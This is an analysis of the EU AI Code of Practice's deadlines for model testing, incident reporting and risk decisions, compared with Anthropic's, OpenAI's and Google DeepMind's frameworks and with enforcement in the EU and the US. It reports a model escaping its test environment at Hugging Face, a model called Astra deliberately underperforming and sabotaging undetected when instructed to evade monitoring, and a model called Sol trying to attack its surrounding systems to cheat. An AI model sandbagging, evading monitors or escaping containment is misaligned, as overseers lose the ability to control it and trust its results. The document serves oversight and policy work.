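The Code's shortest deadlines apply to serious incidents. They run from the day the developer learns, or has good reason to suspect, that its model was directly or indirectly involved in the incident.

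| Harm | Initial report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's parameters | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

These deadlines apply to reports to the authorities, not to assessments. The initial report covers basic facts, such as the dates, the harm, the chain of events and the developer's response. The root cause analysis can come later. The developer must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

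Suppose a developer learns on 1 March 2027 that criminals used its model to break into a bank. The developer must report this by 6 March. If it reports on 6 March and the incident remains unresolved, its first update is due by 3 April. If the break-in undermined the case for releasing the model, the developer must also reassess the model, but the Code sets no date for that. A near miss can require a new assessment without requiring an incident report.

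In its public summary, OpenAI describes an internal plan for detecting and investigating incidents and promises to report them "within the required deadlines", but does not list the deadlines.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic reassesses its models mainly on a regular schedule. Its Risk Reports are due every three to six months and cover every model it has publicly deployed, including older and weaker ones that would fall outside the Code's six-monthly updates. The reports also cover certain internal models, which are subject to a separate 30-day rule.

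Anthropic has kept to this schedule so far. It issued the first report as part of version 3 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The second appeared about five and a half months later, close to the upper limit, on 14 August, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered it that day. The policy requires the third by 14 February 2027.

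But a report can already be out of date when it appears. Since July 2026, the policy has let Anthropic describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. The August report used all 30 days, with a cut-off date of 15 July. Anthropic wanted to avoid adding very recent changes at short notice, which should make its reporting more careful. However, if it changed a model on 16 July and published no separate analysis, the public might not read about the effect on risk until 14 February 2027, almost seven months later.

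Anthropic partly fills these gaps with reports on single models. Its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview includes a section on observations that could change its conclusions, similar to the conditions the Code requires in a Model Report. After the August report, Anthropic included its revised view of misalignment in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic now rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low rather than very low, because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain.

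According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August report also disclosed that the filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's human feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The first Risk Report came out about nine months into this period, so regular reporting doesn't guarantee that a company will find its own mistakes.

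If the missing filters had materially undermined the case for a covered model, the Code would have required an update within a reasonable time, without waiting for a scheduled report. Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic informed the AI Office before August. They know about the failure because Anthropic chose to publish it. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was sceptical of these reports at first but came to value them for such disclosures, though he notes that his view assumes Anthropic is not leaving out the worst.

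In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research. It published two versions of its review, one of the text it originally received and one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves out important information.

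### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's rules

OpenAI's published rules follow the Code's structure but are looser. Every six months, OpenAI will "determine whether to update" the Model Reports for its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if a model's capabilities have not materially changed. The Code's exception also requires the model's propensities and affordances to be unchanged. Under OpenAI's wording, a model with new tools might not need an update if the company decided that the model's underlying abilities were the same.

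OpenAI's summary also omits the rule that a developer must complete its update before a deliberate change goes live. OpenAI promises to update the report "as appropriate after completing a systemic risk assessment", which puts the update after the assessment but doesn't require it before the change goes live. Its yearly Framework review is timed from the dates when the Code and California's law took effect, not from a model's release. As a signatory, OpenAI must still meet the Code's terms.

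The Preparedness Framework covers part of the gap. It applies to significant changes in how OpenAI offers an existing model, such as adding features or letting customers fine-tune it, if they make the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI must then run its automated tests before deployment. It also promises to review its safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working as expected, but the framework sets no regular interval for either the tests or the reviews.

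Google DeepMind's current framework ties its checks of later model versions to rounds of post-training. This should catch a model that has learned something new, but it is less suited to one whose only change is access to new tools.

### A released model gets new tools

Suppose a signatory released one of its most capable models on 1 June 2027, and at first the model could only read and write text. On 1 October, the signatory wants to let the model browse the web and run code, and to raise its inference budget from 20,000 to 200,000 tokens per task, without further training. In a light evaluation, the model's success rate on hacking tasks rises from 12% to 35%.

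| Rules | Required before the change goes live |
|---|---|
| The Code | A full assessment and an updated Model Report |
| Anthropic's policy | No published analysis; one is due on deployment if the company considers this a significantly more capable model |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Automated tests and an internal review, if the model could plausibly reach a threshold that existing safeguards don't address |
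| Google DeepMind's framework | No clear requirement to test again, because there has been no new post-training |

As signatories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have to meet the requirements in the first row for a covered model in the EU, whatever their own policies require. The other rows list what they have promised for launches elsewhere.

Under the Code, the developer would have to test the model with its new tools and budget. If it allowed 20 business days for testing, as in the example, it would have to start by 3 September, ignoring public holidays. It could keep parts of the June assessment that the change didn't affect, such as its study of past cyberattacks.

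The AI Office might still receive the results after the launch. The developer must complete the update before 1 October, but has five business days after confirming the update to share it. If the developer confirmed it on 30 September, the deadline would be 7 October. The possible delay of 15 business days for a first Model Report also applies to updates. If those 15 days are added to the first five, as the wording suggests, the full update could arrive as late as 28 October.

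If the success rate had risen only from 12% to 13%, and other tests had shown equally small changes, the developer could reasonably have launched the tools without a new full assessment. But it could not have skipped the regular update on 1 December on the grounds that nothing had changed. That exception applies only if the model's affordances are unchanged, and the model would have gained a browser and the ability to run code.

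## What must happen when the risk is found too high

An early test is most useful if a bad result can change what the developer does next. Commitment 4 of the Code, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires signatories to decide whether to proceed with a model's development, release or use based on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have their own rules for this decision, all of which now allow the company to consider its rivals' behaviour.

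### How a developer decides what is acceptable

The Code sets no maximum level of risk. Under Measure 4.1, each signatory defines its own risk tiers and must explain why using them keeps the risks acceptable. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do. Two signatories could therefore reach different decisions about identical models.

The Code only partly prevents signatories from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. They must define their criteria in advance, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, stresses, but they may update their Code Framework and have five business days after confirming an update to share it with the AI Office. If a model scored 52% on a test with a limit of 50%, the company could raise the limit to 55% on a Monday, release the model on Tuesday and send the AI Office the new text the following Monday. It would have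 to record the change and justify the new limit, which might be difficult, but the AI Office might not learn of the change until after the release.

The safety margin can also decide the outcome. Suppose a developer is willing to accept 20 successful cyberattacks a year carried out with its model's help, and estimates that there will be 12. If its past estimates have usually been half the true figure, it should add a margin of 100% and allow for 24 attacks, which is too many. With a margin of 50%, it would allow for 18 and could go ahead. Samwald and colleagues require the margin to be "appropriate" and list the uncertainties it must cover, but leave its size to the developer.

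The developer must also consider the risks together. If each of the four compulsory risks had a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and they were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 4%. A developer could find each risk acceptable on its own and still have to judge the combined risk unacceptable.

### How far the rule reaches into training

Measure 4.2 covers development as well as release. Read literally, it means a developer can't continue training a model whose risks it has found unacceptable. The developer must also take appropriate measures before proceeding if the risks are "reasonably foreseeable to be soon not determined to be acceptable".

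In particular, the measure requires the developer to hold back, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, to add safeguards, and to assess the risks again. Only the first of these three steps involves stopping something, and it concerns release. The list does not include pausing a training run, limiting its computing power or deleting a checkpoint.

A developer could therefore argue that it may keep training a dangerous model as long as it doesn't release it. This argument is fairly convincing for misuse by customers, who can't use an unreleased model to build a weapon. It is much less convincing for theft, or for a model that might break out of its test environment. Commitment 6 requires developers to protect a model against theft and unauthorised access throughout its life, though they may strengthen the protection in stages as its abilities grow. The case for pausing training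 is therefore strongest when security is too weak for what the model can do.

The rule can't require developers to stop all training, because the Code's own examples of safeguards include training a model to refuse dangerous requests. A sensible reading is that the developer must stop training that makes the model more dangerous but may continue training that makes it safer, although a single reinforcement learning run can do both.

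The Code doesn't define "soon", but the time needed to prepare safeguards is a natural measure. Suppose a model's score on hacking tasks is rising by four percentage points a week, the developer's limit is 50%, and better security will take six weeks to install. A test at 26% would leave just enough time. If the first test came at 38%, the model would reach the limit in three weeks, and the developer would have to pause training for another three. Early testing can therefore reduce the need for a pause.

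The Code does not specifically require developers to report an unacceptable risk when they find it during training, so the AI Office might not learn of it until later. The Model Report must explain how the developer decided to proceed with development as well as release, but the developer submits it only around the time of release, if it releases the model at all.

### High and Critical capability at OpenAI

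OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is more explicit about when safeguards are due. It defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model at the High level significantly increases existing routes to such harm. A model at the Critical level creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of threat with no ready precedent.

In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High level if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working attacks for them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

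For a model rated High, OpenAI requires security controls during development but most other safeguards only before deployment. For a model rated Critical, it requires safeguards during development even if it does not plan to release the model. If the model is rated Critical in any of the three areas the framework covers, OpenAI must also "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

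This is a clearer instruction to stop than anything in Measure 4.2. But the halt, as written, lasts only until OpenAI has specified the standard. After that, the Safety Advisory Group judges whether the safeguards are sufficient, and the company's leaders can reject its advice, subject to oversight by a board committee. The group aims to make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says the framework "isn't much of a commitment" and objects that it generally doesn't specify how confident OpenAI must be in its safeguards.

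In April 2025, OpenAI left its standard for Critical models for later because it had no such models and expected to update its framework before it had one. The Code allows less delay, because a signatory must outline in its Code Framework the safeguards it would need at each tier.

### Google DeepMind's rule

Google DeepMind treats a model as acceptable for further development and release if it reaches none of the company's capability levels. Since April 2026, these have included "tracked" levels, which are meant to capture significant risks below the critical ones.

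If a model reaches a level, the rule depends on the type of risk. For misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons, safeguards such as refusal training and monitoring must reduce the risk to an acceptable level before external deployment. The framework explicitly excludes internal deployment and further development. For risks from automated AI research and misalignment, the requirement also covers "high-risk internal deployment", but not further development. During training, the company must therefore mainly ensure that the model is adequately secured against theft and unauthorised changes.

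This makes sense if the danger comes from customers, but less so for the break-in at Hugging Face, where a model did damage during testing. Google DeepMind classes cyberattacks as misuse, so its acceptance rule would not require any monitoring during training even if a model reached the critical level for hacking. However, the framework says the company applies safeguards throughout a model's life, so it may well monitor such a model anyway.

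The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the April version an improvement but says it still relies on internal judgement, with limited accountability to outsiders. As a signatory, Google must also apply Measure 4.2, which has no exception for development, to its covered models.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's earlier policy came closest to a strict reading of Measure 4.2. Anthropic described version 2.2 (May 2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks below acceptable levels. The commitment didn't depend on what other companies did.

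Version 3.0 ended this in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it paused while less careful companies continued, they would set the pace and it could lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this has not happened yet, but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

In the current version, 3.4, Anthropic promises a delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one whose contribution to research appears to have helped double the pace of AI progress.

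In the first situation, Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. It will then delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make the same kind of argument. It will then delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

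These promises leave out what may be the most likely case. If Anthropic had two careful rivals and one careless one, all at about the same level, it would have no commitment to delay, because it would have neither a clear lead nor evidence that every competitor was safe. The promises also would not apply to a model that could help design new biological weapons but could not automate AI research.

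Anthropic has softened this somewhat. Since version 3.1 (April 2026), its policy has said that the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. The changelog describes this change as mainly a clarification.

Anthropic's argument is serious, because a pause by one company does little good if a less careful company takes its place. But if every developer promises to pause only when there is evidence that all the others are safe, nobody has to stop first. An unconditional pledge at least gives competitors and governments a commitment to build on. However, a pledge is worth less than it seems if the company would abandon it under pressure, and it may be better for the company to admit before a crisis that it would do so.

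The change could also conflict with the Code. Anthropic promises to acknowledge in its Risk Reports when a model poses significant risks in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If it acknowledged such risks for a model covered by the Code, it would have to explain to the AI Office why it still considered the model's systemic risks acceptable.

### When rivals release without safeguards

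Under OpenAI's framework since April 2025, if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support this.

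These limits are useful, but being safer than the least careful competitor is not a high standard. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. This ordinary review is less visible, because OpenAI doesn't have the same explicit duty to announce that a rival's conduct changed the result.

Google DeepMind's rule is looser. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, the company may conclude that its own release would add little risk. It may also judge its security adequate because it matches that of similar models. The acceptance rule doesn't require the company to announce either decision.

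Under Anthropic's policy, if the company relies on comparisons with rivals in a Risk Report, it must explain there how those comparisons affected the decision. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements make the reasoning easier to check, but they don't limit what Anthropic may decide.

The Code has no general clause of this kind. It does exempt a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one, since a thief would gain little by stealing it. A developer might extend this reasoning to other risks and argue that harm which would happen anyway doesn't "stem" from its model. The Code doesn't clearly rule that out. But Anthropic's broader argument, that careful companies must keep up in order to influence the field, is about the benefits of keeping up. It doesn't show that a particular model's risks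 are acceptable, which is the test under Measure 4.1.

### The Astra case

OpenAI had to apply its Critical level for the first time in August 2026. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the resulting delay perhaps the first public example of a leading developer slowing a model specifically because of its cyber abilities.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
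|---|---|
| Before 7 August | After the Hugging Face break-in, paused model runs in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet new security rules |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning; its largest planned run and many Astra workloads remained on hold |
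| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical |
| 3 September | Released Astra |

On 7 August, OpenAI acted on a preliminary finding, without waiting for proof that Astra had reached the threshold. It extended its monitoring, tightened access to networks and tools, and strengthened protection of the model's parameters.

Part of the slowdown had another cause. According to OpenAI, the two-week training pause followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra. OpenAI used the time to isolate its training systems better and expand its monitoring. It then continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls, but kept some larger runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer.

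It is hard to say whether this met OpenAI's own rule. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown. But the framework calls for halting further development until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard, and some development continued. OpenAI could answer that it had not yet confirmed the Critical rating, or that its new security requirements were that standard. It publicly described many of those requirements but apparently did not publish a revised framework before the release.

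Later tests supported the early warning. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures how well a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. Astra did much better on it than the company's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

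OpenAI nevertheless concluded that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. When tested with requests designed to trick the models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% and Sol refused 59%. In another test, OpenAI gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI also initially gave only a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities.

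These results leave some doubt. If attackers could make 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of getting past the refusals, they would have about an 83% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI's filters and account monitoring would then have to stop them. OpenAI also found that when testers instructed Astra to evade the monitoring of the model itself, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes carry out sabotage, without being detected. OpenAI had seen this behavior mainly in tests designed to provoke it, and in ordinary tests Astra broke fewer rules than Sol. The Code's safety margin must still cover this kind of uncertainty.

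### What the Code required in August

Astra was not yet on the market on 7 August, so OpenAI's full assessment was probably not due. But if Astra was a covered model, Measure 4.2 already applied to its development and use. OpenAI did not know whether Astra had reached the Critical level, but the Code requires developers to act on risks that will foreseeably soon become unacceptable. That requirement fits the situation of a company that "cannot rule out" the highest level in its framework.

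OpenAI held back the release, added safeguards and tested again, which are the three steps the measure names. It also told the public within about a day of reaching its conclusion, which the Code did not require. The Code would not clearly have required OpenAI to stop training completely, as long as it found the risks of the remaining work acceptable.

In other respects, the Code required more than OpenAI's public statements show. OpenAI had to use the criteria in its Code Framework, plus a safety margin, to decide that it was acceptable to continue the smaller training runs in August and restart the large one on the 28th. Its August announcements were mostly about cyberattacks and misalignment, but it also had to consider Astra's other systemic risks and the overall risk. OpenAI may have done this work without publishing it. If it released Astra in the EU on 3 September, its Model Report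 should explain how it decided to proceed at each stage, including when it resumed large-scale training four days before publicly confirming the Critical rating.

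## Who can enforce the timetables

The consequences of missing a deadline depend on whether it comes from the AI Act or from a developer's Code Framework. The Act requires the two-week notice, so the European Commission can probably fine any developer that sends it late, even one that hasn't signed the Code. A signatory that skips a test it promised in its Code Framework has broken a voluntary commitment. To fine that signatory, the Commission would have to show that the lapse also breached a duty in the Act, such as the Article 55 duty to assess systemic risks.

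### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It acts through the AI Office, which has sole authority over general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). National regulators can ask the AI Office to act but can't themselves fine a developer under these rules.

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three powers of the AI Office, in order of increasing severity. Under Article 91, the office can demand documents and other information from the developer. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. Under Article 93, it can require the developer to comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It may first hold a "structured dialogue"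 with the developer, and if the developer offers commitments there, the Commission can make them legally binding.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the Commission's *Article 101* page. To do so, it must find that the developer acted intentionally or negligently. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum would be €15 million, because 3% of its turnover is only €3 million.

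A developer can be fined for breaching the Act, failing to answer a request properly, refusing access for an evaluation, or ignoring a required measure. A developer that ran every test on time could therefore still be fined for describing the tests misleadingly. The Future of Life Institute considers it highly plausible that breaching the Act includes failing to meet procedural duties such as the two-week notice.

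Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the Commission can demand access to a model, including its parameters, its source code and everything the developer's own employees can use. It can also make the developer switch off logs that would track what the evaluators do. PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026) reported that a business association objected to employee access as an inconsistent standard because it differs between companies. The final text kept this level of access but requires it to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives.

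Fines are too slow to stop a release. The developer has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, and the Commission has five years from an infringement to impose a fine. Steps such as a request for documents restart the five years, up to a limit of ten years, not counting time spent in court. But in urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only evidence that points to an infringement at first sight (a prima facie finding).

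Even this power is hard to use before a release, because the full assessment is due only when the model reaches the market. Suppose the AI Office learned on 25 May 2027 that a developer planning a release on 1 June had barely begun its full assessment. The assessment would not yet be late, so the Commission would have to rely on a duty that already applied, such as assessing risks during development, or wait until the release to act.

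Providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This probably protects Google and xAI from fines over the late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. A company might also try to claim the extra time for a new version of an old model, because further training counts as part of one model's life.

The European Commission describes its technical compliance dialogues as the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Its evaluation unit is also small, with 36 staff according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Christoph cites a recommendation from Pour Demain, a policy organisation, that at least 160 people should supervise general-purpose models by 2030. He also notes that the Commission's early cases against large online platforms, under another EU law,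 produced no fines in their first year.

### What signing the Code changes

The Code states in its objectives that following it "does not constitute conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act. Developers may rely on the Code to show that they comply, but only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and no such standard yet covers the full systemic risk assessment.

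The caveat also has a practical purpose. If following the Code conclusively proved compliance with the AI Act, a company could write a weak plan, carry it out exactly and be safe from any challenge.

Signing has benefits, but they are less definite. The Commission has promised signatories more trust, while companies that have not signed, such as Meta, can expect more requests for information and must answer in more detail. When the Commission sets a fine, Article 101 requires it to consider commitments made under a code of practice, which should help a company that has largely kept them.

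Signing the Code also gives the regulator trigger points to check a company against. Meta hasn't signed, so those trigger points don't apply to it, but it must still show that its testing is adequate. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* notes that the Code informs how the Commission judges the alternatives non-signatories choose. Meta may therefore have to explain why it tests less often than a signatory does.

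### The first requests for information

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers began. Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55.

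Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the fullest public account of the questions in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission asked how companies prevent people or AI systems from stealing their models, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor use after release. Separately, it asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen did not name the recipients, but said some developers had received no request because the Commission was already in close contact with them.

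The topics Virkkunen listed did not include the timing of tests, during training or before release. The question about external evaluators is the closest, because the Code normally requires outside testing as part of the full assessment. Security also matters before release, since a thief can steal an unfinished model. The AI Office may have asked about test dates in unpublished questions, but her choice of topics suggests that test dates were not its first concern.

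If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

In October, attention turned to the summer's incidents. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic about the risks of their models, though it is unclear whether it had sent new requests or was following up on those from August. According to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), Virkkunen urged companies to release their newest models only after they pass safety tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act applies at all when a model escapes from a test environment. If it does not, a company could also dispute the AI Office's right to demand documents about the escape.

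### How the AI Office could learn of a skipped test

Suppose that a first-time signatory's Code Framework promises a light evaluation every two weeks during training. Its main run lasts from 8 March to 19 April 2027, so tests are due on 22 March, 5 April and 19 April. The company skips the second one because its engineers are busy. The AI Office would receive or could request the following documents:

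| Document | When the AI Office gets it | What it reveals about the skipped test |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of the compute estimate | Within two weeks after the developer learns it will pass the threshold | Nothing |
| Code Framework | Within five business days of confirmation | That the company promised a test |
| Model Report | By release, or up to 15 business days later | Possibly nothing |
| Records of evaluations | On request | That there is no result for 5 April |

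The Code doesn't clearly require the Model Report to list every light evaluation. The records required by Measure 10.1 are more useful, since signatories must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and the results for at least ten years after release. But the AI Office would have to ask for these records and compare them with the Framework.

The company would also have to record the lapse in its yearly review. But if it released the model on 1 June 2027, that review might not be due until 1 June 2028, almost 14 months after the skipped test.

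The comparison is possible only because this Framework sets dates. If the promise were vaguer, the AI Office would have to argue that two tests were too few, a matter of judgement that would be much harder to prove.

An evaluation under Article 92 could fill part of the gap. Evaluators with the same access as employees could search internal files for the missing result. If the company had saved a copy of the model from early April, the evaluators could run the test themselves to find out what the company would have learned at the time. By then, though, the model might have been on sale for months.

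The AI Office may learn more from people than from documents. Mätzler writes that the office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on a model. An engineer who knew that the April test had not happened could report it the same day. The Act's scientific panel of independent experts can also send the AI Office a formal alert about a model. According to the Future of Life Institute, the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers.

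Serious incidents are more visible than skipped tests, but even they have led to complaints about how information is shared. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) quotes Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, as saying that the EU learned of the break-in at Hugging Face from a company blog post. That complaint may not be entirely fair, because Euractiv has reported that OpenAI notified the EU under the Act.

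GovAI found limited visibility into how developers escalate and respond to biological risk findings before and after deployment. It recommends that developers link each capability threshold to a named response. A regulator could then check, for example, whether a developer whose model scored high in March took the promised action in April.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, wants developers to disclose their judgement calls too, including the decision to stop testing. She cites OpenAI's decision to count a refusal as a success when it tested what GPT-6 Astra could do. That is a cautious choice, but another company could count refusals as failures and report a much lower score for a similar model.

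### Evaluators inside the companies

The AI Office is considering whether outsiders should work inside the companies for longer periods. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 online workshop on "embedded evaluations". In these evaluations, independent evaluators would get access similar to an employee's to a developer's internal models, systems, staff and documents.

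The AI Office's questions for the workshop include whether evaluators should see incident records and logs of internal use, whether they should hear about new training methods in advance, and whether they should be present continuously or only at intervals. An evaluator who was there throughout training could notice on 5 April that no test had taken place, which one who visited twice a year might miss.

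Noticing a lapse is of limited use if the evaluator can't tell anyone. The workshop will also discuss what evaluators may publish, and on what grounds a developer could delay or redact their findings. A right to report directly to the AI Office would help enforcement more than publishing would, because it would not depend on what the developer let them publish.

For now, such access depends on the companies. OpenAI has begun its own pilot. Martino Lena notes that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, and that a few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedding outside evaluators.

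Martino Lena writes that Hungary has proposed going further and placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies. If the teams were made up of EU officials, they would not depend on the developer for their contracts. The Commission can already obtain access for an evaluation, but a permanent presence would probably need the company's consent or a change in the law. Placing two people at each of the 5 to 15 developers that the Code's drafters had in mind would also take up 10 to 30 of the evaluation unit's 36 posts.

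### Company promises and American law

A company can change the dates in its own framework. Anthropic doubled its testing interval after missing a deadline by three days, and later dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. It explained both changes publicly, but no outside body had to approve them.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to comply with the framework they publish under it. The duty applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. If they materially change the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days.

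New York's RAISE Act, which the state amended to follow the Californian law closely, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

| | AI Act | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | European Commission | California's attorney general | New York's attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
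| If a company breaks its own framework | The Commission must show a breach of the Act | This is itself a violation | This is itself a violation |

The American penalties are small for a company with billions in revenue, but a violation is simpler to prove. California's attorney general would only have to show that the company did not do what it had promised. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment by the time they release a new frontier model. Under the Code, that information may go only to the AI Office.

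SB 53 sets no test dates, so a company is bound to a schedule for testing during training only if it puts one in the framework it publishes under the law. Anthropic has a separate framework for SB 53, so the three-to-six-month deadline for its Risk Reports is enforceable in California only if that framework includes it. However, the law does require large developers to send the state a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks from internal use of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set.

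A federal agency may also be able to hold companies to their public statements. *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (CBS News, 2026) reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating possible violations of consumer protection law. The agency reportedly sought documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Axios, 2026).

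The agency can act against deceptive business practices, and a company that advertises a safety procedure it doesn't follow may be deceiving its customers. The agency would have to show that the claim mattered to customers, which is easier for a privacy promise than for the date of a test during training. For a first offence, it can usually obtain only an order to stop, but it can seek a fine if the company breaks that order.

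## What the Code took from company practice and what companies have changed since

The Code's drafters revised its deadlines three times in eight months. They took some deadlines from the companies' own frameworks and dropped others after companies objected. Since then, most leading companies have rewritten their frameworks, and OpenAI has published a document explaining how it follows the Code.

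### The deadlines in successive drafts

The European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024) announced the first draft on 14 November 2024. The draft required "continuous assessment" of models with systemic risk, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published first draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). The drafters received 354 written submissions on it, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Five weeks after the first draft, they replaced the word "continuous", which they now called "generic", with a list of specific points in a model's life.

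The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (19 December 2024) was in several ways the strictest version on timing. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues' *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025) loosened the timing requirements, and the drafters changed them again before July.

| Stage | December 2024 | March 2025 | July 2025 (final) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework ready | Before the final training run | During planning, and at most four weeks after the notice to the Commission | Four weeks after the notice or two weeks before release, whichever comes first |
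| During training | Risk assessment at preset milestones | Risk assessment at milestones documented before training | Light evaluations at trigger points |
| Early report on the planned model | None | Four weeks after the notice | None |
| Internal use | Risk assessment before internal deployment | No separate deadline | No separate deadline |
| After release | Risk assessment at least every six months | New report when the risk materially changes | New report when the risk materially changes, and usually every six months for the most capable models |

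The December draft's example of testing during training appears to be taken directly from company practice. It suggested testing at every two- to fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's interval at the time was twofold and Anthropic's was fourfold, while Google DeepMind's sixfold interval fell outside the range. The draft also improved on the company rules, which concentrated the tests in the first days of a long run, by suggesting larger compute increases between tests early in training and smaller ones later.

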